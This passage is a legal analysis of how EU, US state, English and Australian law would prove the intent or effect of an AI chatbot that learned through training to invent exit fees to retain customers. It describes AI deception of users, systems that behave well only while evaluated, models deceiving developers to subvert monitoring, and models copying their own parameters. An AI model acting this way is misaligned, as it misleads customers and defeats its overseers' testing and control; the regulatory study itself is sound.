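Medical-device law has dealt with a similar problem for much longer, because whether a product is a medical device can depend on what its maker intends. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule 21 CFR 801.4 defines a device's intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its labelling. The agency can show this intent from labelling, advertising, statements, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution. It can also rely on a firm's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose the firm never advertised. Since a 2021 amendment, however, the agency cannot rely solely on a firm's knowledge that health care providers use an authorised device for an unapproved purpose.

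The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose much as the AI Act does, based on labels, instructions, promotional material and the maker's clinical evaluation. Two rulings of the Court of Justice, both under an earlier directive, show how far a maker's stated purpose can determine whether a product counts as a medical device. In *Brain Products* (2012), a German company tried to stop a competitor, BioSemi, from selling a system for recording brain activity without certification as a medical device. BioSemi answered that it did not intend the system for medical use. The Court held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

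*Snitem* (2017) concerned software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. The Court held that such software is a medical device in respect of a function that uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even though the software does not act on the body. Software that only stores or transmits such data is not a medical device. Here the purpose followed almost directly from what the software did. The two rulings are compatible. A recorder of brain signals has uses in research as well as medicine, so whether it is a medical device depends on the maker's intention, but it is hard to think of a non-medical reason to check a patient's prescription for an overdose.

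An enforcer who borrowed the American approach could treat the chatbot's reward as part of the product's design and offer it as evidence in its own right that the company intended the chatbot to keep customers. But even objective intent is the intent of the people responsible, so the chatbot's tendency to invent fees is poor evidence of that intent until the company learns about it and keeps the chatbot running.

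### When someone else changes the purpose

A system's purpose can change after its provider has sold it. Under paragraph 1 of *Article 25*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
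- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the system becomes high-risk as a result.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) illustrates the last of these. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the project had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In the paper's example, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants. The new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't altered the underlying model.

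The case is less clear when the company gives the chat system to all its employees and some human resources staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems. That is a fair concern, since a company could acquire a provider's duties because an employee used the system in a way that management never approved.

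When a new provider takes over a system, the original provider loses that status but must help its successor. Since the 2026 amendments, this includes handing over technical documentation and disclosing known limitations and failure modes. These disclosures could give enforcers valuable evidence of what the original provider knew about unwanted behaviour. The original provider is exempt from helping if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement might do little to keep a system out of the high-risk category under the draft guidelines, but it could still spare the provider from sharing its files.

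### When the system changes by itself

Each of Article 25's three triggers requires a company to do something. Suppose the cancellation chatbot can offer customers instalment plans, and it learns from live conversations to offer them only to people whose messages suggest they will pay. This is close to assessing creditworthiness, which Annex III lists as a high-risk use when a provider intends a system for it. But no company has put its name on the system, modified it or announced a new purpose. CERRE concludes that the rule on changed purposes is "not well-suited" to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than a deliberate choice.

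The position is different for a system that is already high-risk. Article 3(23) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines a substantial modification as "a change to an AI system" after its release, without specifying who must make it. A change that meets the definition requires a new conformity assessment. For a high-risk system that acquires an unintended goal, an authority would have to work through these questions:

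1. Has the system itself changed since its release?
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the original conformity assessment? Under *Recital 128*, continued learning is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them.
3. Does the change affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy or human oversight?

A change to the intended purpose would also satisfy the last step, but a system cannot rewrite its provider's documents, so in practice the authority would have to show an effect on compliance. It is not enough for a provider to reply that it planned for the system to go on learning. As CERRE points out, the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, and a provider is unlikely to have assessed a goal it never expected.

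The authority will sometimes be unable to answer the first question. If the chatbot keeps citing an exit fee after the company launches a tariff without one, the company's prices have changed but the chatbot has not. CERRE gives an example from a hospital, where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. A routine update to the first system can make the second perform worse, even though nobody has changed the second and the update may not be a substantial modification of either.

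Systems outside the high-risk category have no conformity assessment to compare a change with, so an unintended goal does not by itself trigger either rule, but the provider's own conduct can. If the telecoms company noticed what the chatbot was doing with instalment plans and started to advertise "smart credit decisions", its statements would give the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The same argument is weaker but still possible where a company knowingly relies on the new behaviour without saying so publicly. An investigator should therefore compare the date on which the behaviour appeared with the dates of later marketing and internal decisions. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be a good place to settle whether knowing reliance is enough.

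Legislators can write rules that go beyond intended purpose. One of the prohibitions introduced by Regulation 2026/1744 bans providers from marketing a system intended to make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also applies when the system's design, training or capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the safeguards are inadequate. No equivalent rule makes a system high-risk because of what it foreseeably learns to do.

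### Do fixed purposes suit AI agents?

Agents make this harder, because a provider may sell one agent for thousands of tasks and leave it to choose the steps. CERRE describes a general-purpose assistant to which the provider adds planning and external tools. Once a company connects the assistant to its internal systems, it may begin to contribute to high-risk purposes that no one deployed it for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites other critics who argue that the Act assumes distinct products with stable risks and fixed roles for the companies involved.

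*AI Agents Under EU Law* answers that classification depends on an agent's field of use, the actions it takes and the people it affects, all of which a provider can investigate. The provider should start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. Someone who builds a platform for other companies' agents can either restrict high-risk uses by both contractual and technical means, or design for the strictest rules that would apply to foreseeable uses.

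This reply has merit because an inventory limits what an agent can do regardless of its goals. An agent with no access to job applications cannot rank the applicants. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines also supports the reply. If a provider markets an agent for any office task without consistent exclusions, the agent is probably high-risk from the start, so its classification would change little if it later started doing recruitment work. The drawback is that a great many general-purpose agents would be subject to high-risk duties because of uses that most of their customers never attempt.

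The reply works less well for an agent that has a narrow stated purpose and broad access. It is also limited because, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* acknowledges, a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace does not currently satisfy the Act's requirements. An authority could use this against a provider by showing that the provider had lost track of the agent's behaviour, without proving what the agent's new goal was.

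In a footnote, the paper assigns systems that change their own goals without external intervention to "the domain of science fiction". This may be defensible if it means systems that rewrite their goals with no outside influence. But an enforcer is more likely to meet a system that picked up unwanted behaviour in training, like the chatbots that Williams and colleagues studied. The footnote doesn't quite rule out such a system, because training is an outside influence.

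### What the documents prove about the chatbot

Based on its provider's documents, the cancellation chatbot is almost certainly not high-risk. Its stated purpose is to answer billing questions, which is not in Annex III. *AI Agents Under EU Law* surveys common agents and lists only the AI Act's transparency duties, in Article 50, for customer-service agents, unless a company integrates the agents into credit or insurance decisions. The Act's prohibitions still apply, including the one on manipulation.

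An authority should still read more than the billing page. If the company also advertised the chatbot as able to "sort out anything on your account" and let it approve instalment plans, paragraph 12 might make assessing creditworthiness part of its intended purpose. The company could prevent this by excluding credit decisions from the chatbot's stated uses in all its materials and, more convincingly, by removing the chatbot's power to approve the plans.

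Regulators would probably have better evidence if the telecoms company had bought the chatbot from a software firm. The billing page offers consumers help with their bills, but a business customer wants to know what it will get for its money, so a slide in the software firm's sales presentation might promise 15% fewer cancellations. That slide would be good evidence that retention was part of the intended purpose, and it might reveal a training objective that the billing page leaves out. But keeping customers is not a high-risk use either, and the slide would not show that anyone intended to keep them by lying.

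## Rules that look at effects and tendencies

An enforcer does not always have to show that someone intended to deceive. The AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation because of their effect on people, and separate rules for the most capable AI models make developers examine how a model tends to behave. Both sets of rules cover behaviour that nobody intended, but they require very different evidence.

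### Two bans on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans significantly harmful manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) bans significantly harmful exploitation of certain vulnerable groups. An authority has to prove every condition of the ban it is enforcing.

| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing the system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
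| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Objective or effect | Materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have | Materially distorting behaviour |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

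A plausible causal link must also connect the technique to the changed behaviour, and that behaviour to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, counts this link as a fifth condition. The Bundesnetzagentur's summary repeats the condition about techniques under Article 5(1)(b), but the Act does not require it there.

The Commission's narrower 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only if the system used them "in order to" distort someone's behaviour, so an authority would have had to prove an aim. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 replaced "in order to" with "the objective to or the effect of", and the Parliament's position of June 2023 also covered effects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques. That addition matters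 for the cancellation chatbot, because a false fee stated in plain text is not subliminal.

### Techniques that nobody chose

The most detailed official interpretation is the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The Commission approved them in February 2025 and, according to the Italian legal site BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), enacted them that July. Like the guidelines on the definition of AI, they are not binding.

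Paragraph 69 of the February text says the ban on manipulative techniques covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". The European Commission describes two ways this can happen. The training data may contain many examples of manipulation, or the system may be trained on people's judgements of its answers and learn to manipulate those people because doing so earns better scores. Paragraph 73 makes the same point about deception, which systems may learn "simply because this increases their performance" on a task, for example through reinforcement learning. This is very close to what happened with the cancellation chatbot.

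The Commission's other example of learned deception is a system that detects when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it once the evaluation is over. Article 5(1)(a) could apply even though the system has not misled a customer. The evaluator may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected, and the Act also covers harm to "another person", so the victims need not be the people deceived.

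Under paragraph 82 of the guidelines, the objective of distorting behaviour may be the provider's, the deployer's or the system's own, "within the implicit objectives it may pursue". In a footnote, the European Commission refers to the Act's definition of an AI system and accepts that implicit objectives can be deceptive even if nobody programmed the system to deceive. This supports the broad reading of "implicit objectives", on which a system can have objectives that nobody assigned to it. The same paragraph distinguishes a manipulative objective from the intended purpose, because a provider that wants to manipulate people will rarely say so in its sales material.

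Paragraph 82 doesn't explain how to prove an objective that belongs only to the system. Its main example is a chatbot designed to influence purchases with subliminal messages, and investigators could examine that chatbot's design.

### Incidental results and hallucinations

The European Commission does not count "merely incidental" manipulation as a purposefully manipulative technique, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions wherever significant harm is reasonably likely. Generative systems that incidentally produce false information, or "hallucinate", may also fall outside the ban on deceptive techniques. This applies particularly if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and if the system is not intended for or used in sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections.

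The guidelines need an exception like this because all language models sometimes make false statements. But they define a hallucination as fabricated or incorrect content that the developers did not intend. That definition covers the chatbot's false fee and every other deception that a system learns without its developers intending it. The exception therefore depends on the word "incidentally", which the guidelines do not define.

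On a sensible reading, a false statement is incidental if it has no systematic connection with what the training rewarded. The chatbot's errors are probably incidental if it gets opening hours and fees wrong about equally often and its mistakes about fees favour the customer as often as the company. They are probably not incidental if it is wrong only about the cost of leaving. This test uses statistics on the system's output and does not depend on anybody's state of mind.

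### What "purposefully" still adds

Article 5(1)(a) refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and it is not obvious why it includes the word "purposefully" if the Act covers manipulation that nobody intended. In ordinary English, the word could modify both "manipulative" and "deceptive". The European Commission applies it only to "manipulative" and treats deceptive techniques as a separate category, which covers false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people. On this interpretation, an authority that can prove a false statement does not need to show purpose.

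The word "purposefully" still matters for manipulation that involves no falsehood. Suppose the chatbot never mentions a fee and instead drags out conversations until customers give up. Under paragraph 67, purposefully manipulative techniques are ones that "are designed or objectively aim to" influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. Because the test includes what a technique "objectively" aims to do, an authority can look at what the technique does. Slow replies caused by overloaded servers would wear customers down only as a side effect. But if the chatbot is slow only with customers who want to leave, and training made it slower because delay kept them, there is a good case that the technique objectively aims to wear them down.

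The Commission's treatment of precautions fits the word "purposefully" less well. Under paragraph 69, a provider can apparently lose the exception for incidental manipulation by failing to take precautions, but whether a provider tested its system has no bearing on whether the system's behaviour was incidental. This looks more like a rule about the provider's fault than an interpretation of "purposefully", and Article 5 contains no such rule. The result may be good policy, because it gives providers a reason to look for manipulation before they release a system. But the Court of Justice might not accept it, since the Commission itself advises interpreting the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

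When an authority assesses harm, paragraph 94 also makes it particularly relevant whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen significant harm and whether it took appropriate measures against it. Harm from external factors that the company could neither foresee nor control does not count. The Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their private life. It would therefore be wise for an authority that relies on effect to collect evidence about what the company foresaw and did, much as it would in a negligence inquiry, even though it does not have to prove intention.

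### The objection to giving a machine a purpose

Critics can object that words like "purposefully" ascribe an intention to a statistical system. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) make a general argument of this kind in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, with the EU AI Act as their main example. They think words borrowed from psychology carry assumptions about beings with bodies, personal histories and inner lives. They take no position on whether AI systems have inner states, but they argue that behaviour that would reveal a certain state in a person is not reliable evidence of that state in an AI agent.

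Lasser-Chere and colleagues open with the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in February 2023 professed love for a journalist and threatened users. Microsoft explained that long conversations could "confuse" the model, and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues would have preferred Microsoft to say that the outputs departed from their expected statistical profile, which might have directed attention to automatic detectors and filters. They concede that the limit was defensible and that they cannot show different wording would have led to different decisions.

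An authority that wants to make a claim about how a system behaves in new conditions should test it in those conditions. An authority that finds five hundred conversations in which the chatbot invented a fee might otherwise think of it as a dishonest employee and assume that it would lie about other things too. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that an agent's consistent behaviour reflects stable operating conditions and does not predict what it will do in new ones. That seems too strong, since, as they accept elsewhere, past behaviour is some guide to future behaviour even for ordinary software.

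One of their complaints doesn't apply here. They object to describing a deployed agent as "learning" from its users, because its parameters are normally fixed by then, but they accept the word when it describes training. The Commission's remarks about learned manipulation are about training, and the cancellation chatbot is still training on live conversations.

The best answer to the objection is that an authority can apply Article 5 without deciding whether the chatbot had a purpose. It can rely on effect for the third condition, and it can do the same for the second because the Commission defines deceptive techniques partly by their effect. The authority would then argue that the chatbot's replies contained false statements about a fee and that these statements caused customers to stay.

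Authorities can still rely on "objective" when a person has the goal. If a provider deliberately designs a chatbot to frighten customers into staying, proving this satisfies the third condition and also makes a higher fine more likely. When only the system has the goal, "effect" is usually easier to establish. Under paragraph 84 of the European Commission's guidelines, the effect need not have fully occurred if there are sufficient indications that it is likely or that the system could produce it. An authority would therefore gain little by proving the system's own objective, which is harder.

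### Tendencies of the most capable models

Article 5 applies to systems on the market or in use. The European Commission notes that the Act does not cover research and testing before release. The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, describes one way to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and it is voluntary. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Providers that have not signed must still fulfil the Act's duties another way. The chairs of the drafting group assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses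 systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed that threshold.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that providers must always assess under the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Providers must also consider sources of risk other than a model's capabilities, including its propensities. For example, a model that is capable of writing a convincing lie may also have a propensity to lie, meaning that it often does so without being asked.

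Several of the Code's measures would produce evidence about unintended goals:

- Measure 3.2 covers evaluations of a model's capabilities, propensities, access to tools and effects. Providers must include open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours" and "emergent properties".
- Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release. Providers must normally give independent evaluators access to the model, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safety measures.
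- Measure 7.1 requires a report to the European Commission's AI Office that describes the model's propensities and specifies how the provider intends the model to operate, including the principles it should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions.

Measure 7.1 may be the most useful to an enforcer, because the provider has to put its intentions and its findings in the same report. Suppose a provider specifies that its model should never mislead users, but its tests show that the model often misleads them when this helps it finish a task. The AI Office would then have written evidence of a tendency the provider did not want, and proof that the provider knew about it. Experimental evidence is still needed to establish how well such tests measure propensities.

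The European Commission's Code gives propensities less weight when a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, providers normally sort risks into tiers. They must define these tiers by the model's capabilities and may also take its propensities into account. This makes some sense because a model with a bad tendency but little ability to act on it is not very dangerous. But two models with the same capabilities and very different tendencies could end up in the same tier.

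The Code also makes it easier to find out who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must allocate four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that it works. An investigator trying to find out who ignored a bad test result could start with this allocation.

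### When enforcement began

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can request information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves these powers for cases where discussions are not enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

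The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the same starting date for enforcing the bans on manipulation, which have applied since February 2025. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities handle most others, which would include a telecoms company's chatbot built on another firm's model. The AI Office also has a secure channel for people who work with the providers it supervises to report possible violations. One such report could be better evidence of what a provider knew than extensive testing.

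### Incidents that developers have to report

Under the European Commission's Code, providers must also report serious incidents. The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A model copying its own parameters out of secure storage counts as a cybersecurity breach. The final report must analyze the root cause, including the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them.

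The Code defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour that evades oversight. Because this definition refers to a pattern, it mostly avoids the difficulty with "purposefully". But the Code sets no reporting deadline for cases where a model deceives its developer without causing serious harm or a breach. A provider would deal with these cases mainly through its risk assessment and model report.

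American state law is more direct on this point. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, name California's Senate Bill 53 alongside the EU Code as a framework that addresses loss of control. The California law has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

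- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

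The last kind requires no actual harm. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer can test for this behaviour without reporting every instance the test produces. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report.

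As amended, New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but sets a general deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered a model that autonomously did something no user had requested, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would have suited unintended goals better, because it did not require anyone to classify the behaviour as deceptive.

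California's wording also has no equivalent of "or the effect". The model must use deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls, so a developer could reply that its model produced false reports but did not aim to subvert anything. An enforcer would probably have to argue from the function the reports served, for example by showing that they appeared mainly when accurate ones would have led the developer to stop the model. The objection to ascribing intentions to machines is therefore a bigger problem for this rule than for Article 5.

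### What an enforcer has to prove

| | Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | EU duties on systemic risk | California's deception incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Providers of the most capable models | Developers of the most capable models |
| About the system | What it did to people's decisions, or was capable of doing | Usually its risks and tendencies, as background | That it deceived its developer to subvert controls |
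| About the company | Not intention, but foresight and precautions matter | That it failed to assess or reduce a risk properly | That it failed to report the incident |
| Harm | Significant, at least reasonably likely | Not required | Not required, but the risk of catastrophe must have increased |

The duties on systemic risk are easier to enforce in one respect, because the AI Office does not have to prove that a model deceives people before acting against a provider that never tested for deception. The duties help less when a provider tested competently, reported honestly and missed something. Article 5 could still apply to the system, because manipulation does not become incidental when competent testing fails to detect it. But the provider would have a good argument that it could not have foreseen the harm.

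### Article 5 and the cancellation chatbot

The telecoms company put the chatbot into service and uses it, so the first condition is met. The false fee is misleading information that influences customers' decisions, so it is a deceptive technique unless the company can rely on the exception for hallucinations. An authority should expect the company to claim that exception. A notice that customers are talking to an AI system would be a weak defence, because it does not tell them that the fee is false.

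To answer the company, the authority could check a sample of the chatbot's statements about leaving. Suppose it finds 80 false ones, of which 78 exaggerate the cost. Such a split would be almost impossible if errors were equally likely in both directions, but they may not be, since exit fees are common in telecoms and a language model might assume one by default. It would be better to compare the chatbot's statements with those it made before the company began to reward it for keeping customers. If false claims about fees were rare then and became common during training, it is hard to call them incidental.

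The company's own records might also prove the effect. Because the chatbot's replies vary by chance, some customers heard the false claim about a fee and similar customers did not, much as in a randomised experiment. In the earlier example, 75 of every 100 wavering customers stayed after hearing the claim, compared with 60 of every 100 who got an accurate answer. So for every 100 customers who heard the claim, about 15 made a decision they would not otherwise have made. Early records would be the most reliable, because once a chatbot has learned which customers are easily frightened, it no longer chooses its replies at random.

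A case under Article 5(1)(a) would probably fail on harm. Suppose each of those 15 customers pays €25 a month for another six months, or €150. If 10,000 wavering customers heard of the fee, about 1,500 stayed because of it and paid €225,000 in total. The European Commission treats the scale of a harm as relevant, but it also requires the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", and €150 would probably not be enough for most people. The company also told the chatbot to be accurate, though this is a weak precaution if nobody checked whether it was.

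The answer could be different if the chatbot had learned to invent fees mainly for customers who were heavily in debt. The guidelines recognise over-indebtedness as a possible vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), and €150 matters more to someone who cannot pay the rent. According to the European Commission, inadvertent bias does not automatically amount to exploitation, but a company that knows of unlawful discrimination and likely significant harm, and does not correct it, should count as exploiting the people affected. By analogy, if the company ignored an engineer's warning about indebted customers, the practice could be prohibited even if the company never meant the chatbot to single them out.

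Consumer law is more promising for the ordinary customer. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm, and an authority needs to show only that a misleading practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The conversation logs and the comparison between 75 and 60 would be good evidence of that.

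## How the law decides what a company intended

A prosecutor who charges the telecoms company with fraud generally has to prove that someone acted dishonestly, knowing that a statement was false or might be, whereas an authority enforcing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A company has no mind of its own, so courts use rules of attribution, which treat the acts, knowledge or intentions of certain people as the company's. Courts and legislators developed these rules with human staff in mind, and the rules are harder to apply to the cancellation chatbot because it may have learned to deceive customers without anyone at the company wanting it to.

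### Whose mind counts

American federal courts use the broadest of the traditional rules. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction after its assistant traffic manager gave sugar shippers illegal rebates. A statute made the railway answerable for its agents' acts, and the Court reasoned that a company acts only through its people and profits from what they do, so the law can treat their purposes as the company's own. Under the doctrine that developed from this case, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee can be quite junior, and the company is usually guilty even if it had forbidden the conduct.

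A human sales agent who invented an exit fee to keep customers could therefore make the telecoms company guilty of fraud, even if the company had told the agent to be accurate. If the chatbot tells customers the same thing, no employee has committed a crime for which the company could be held liable. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that the doctrine assumes a culpable human whose intent passes to the company. This is an awkward result, because a company could reduce its risk of criminal liability by replacing its sales staff with software that deceives just as many people.

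English law has traditionally been much narrower. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced packets and put out full-price ones, and the branch manager failed to notice. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the offence was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords held that the branch manager was another person. Only the board and the few senior people to whom it had delegated full control of part of the business counted as Tesco itself, as its "directing mind". This rule makes large companies harder to convict than small ones, because their directors are further from the daily work.

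Parliament has since widened the rule. Since 26 December 2023, under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, an organisation commits a listed economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run them. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, was designed to extend the rule to all offences. Criminal statutes rarely apply to past conduct, so a prosecutor who wants to charge something other than an economic crime needs to check which rule was in force when the conduct took place.

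The chatbot is not an individual, so it cannot be a senior manager even if it handles every cancellation the company receives. Under a newer British offence, in force since September 2025, a large organisation is liable if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. The organisation can be liable even if its directors knew nothing, but this offence also requires a person who committed the fraud. It therefore does not cover a chatbot that invents a fee without anyone's knowledge.

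### Shared knowledge and corporate culture

Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as the law required. A federal appeals court approved an instruction letting the jury add together what different employees knew, because a company could otherwise protect itself by dividing up its information.

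At the telecoms company, the pricing team may know there is no exit fee, while the call centre knows that customers keep asking about one the chatbot mentioned. Together they know the chatbot is misinforming people. The doctrine is less useful if the false statements appear only in conversation logs that nobody has read. A prosecutor could argue that a company knows what is in its records, but that would go beyond adding up what its employees know.

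Adding up knowledge also does not produce an intention. The bank had to have acted wilfully, which the court treated as a separate question, and it considered the bank's indifference to its reporting duties relevant to the answer. Mukherjee and Chang describe the doctrine as combining employees' purposes and knowledge, but the passage they quote from the judgment refers only to knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to let a jury find a dishonest state of mind by combining innocent pieces of information held by different people. If everyone at the telecoms company wanted satisfied customers and low cancellation rates, combining those purposes does not produce a wish to deceive.

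A rule in Australia's federal Criminal Code depends less on individuals. A company has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can establish authorisation or permission by proving that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. "Culture" includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices.

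Under this rule, a prosecutor could argue that the telecoms company rewarded the chatbot for every customer who stayed, without checking whether its replies were true, and that this practice "led to" false claims. The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone wanted those claims made. Showing that the company committed the act would be difficult, because the Code attributes to a company the acts of its employees, agents and officers, and a chatbot is not obviously any of these. The prosecutor's best answer is probably that the company itself makes the statements on its website, whether they come from a chatbot or a price list. Prosecutors have seldom used the provisions on culture, so there is little case law to show whether a court would agree.

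### Reading intention from a company's systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has developed a theory that does not require a guilty individual. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) calls it "systems intentionality". Under this theory, a company both has and reveals its state of mind through the systems of conduct, policies and practices it actually uses.

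Bant compares the company to a cook who follows a recipe. An observer can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, and it doesn't matter whether a food processor mixes the batter or a helper is daydreaming. If the cook claims to be making a cake but keeps producing pancakes, the observer should conclude that it is a pancake recipe. For a company, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The court identifies the system as it works in practice, including the safeguards it lacks and what the company does about complaints.
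2. Running a system is deliberate conduct. Whether the company also intended a particular result is a separate question, which the court answers objectively from the system's features.
3. The court presumes that the company knows the features its system needs in order to work.
4. If the company says that a result was a mistake, it has to prove this. The claim becomes less believable if the result keeps recurring and the company changes nothing.

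The main judicial support comes from the High Court of Australia's decision in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College sold online vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. It knew that recruiters might enrol people who were unsuitable or did not realise what they were signing, and it had safeguards against this. According to Bant, about half the students withdrew before the college could claim their fees. The college then removed the safeguards, and its income rose sharply.

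The law firm JWS (2024) reports that the judges unanimously held that the college had engaged in unconscionable conduct, which Australian consumer law prohibits. Justice Gordon wrote that companies "'think' and act through systems" and that systems are "inherently purposive". Justice Edelman found that the college had the necessary intention because it had chosen misconduct by its recruiters, or the enrolment of unsuitable students, as a means of maximising profit, even though it might not have desired the misconduct for its own sake.

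How much this supports the theory is debatable. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, reads Gordon as adopting systems reasoning with the support of Justices Steward and Beech-Jones, while Edelman developed a related approach. That would make four of the seven judges. Bant is more cautious, calling Steward's and Beech-Jones's endorsement "arguable" and the Court's endorsement of the theory "partial and constrained". The legal magazine LSJ reports that courts can attribute intentions directly from a company's systems "in an appropriate case", which seems a fair summary.

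Other readings go further. Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, published by the University of Melbourne, says the decision extends to wrongdoing through the use of AI. The case involved human recruiters, so this is a prediction, although Edelman did mention the actions of "automated processes". The law firm Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* says a company's intention is irrelevant if its system creates a foreseeable risk that then materialises. That may be right for unconscionable conduct, but a prosecutor in a fraud case would still have to prove intention. Cheong also sees English courts moving towards systems reasoning, but the examples are cases about a parent company's duty of care, which do not require proof of intention.

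### What are the terms of a trained system?

Bant's account explicitly covers automated tools. On this view, code has no autonomy, and a court can find the company's choices in a tool's default settings, guiding parameters and general design. This works well for software that follows rules a person wrote. If the telecoms company had programmed a chatbot to mention a fee whenever a customer typed "cancel", a court would have little doubt about what the company intended.

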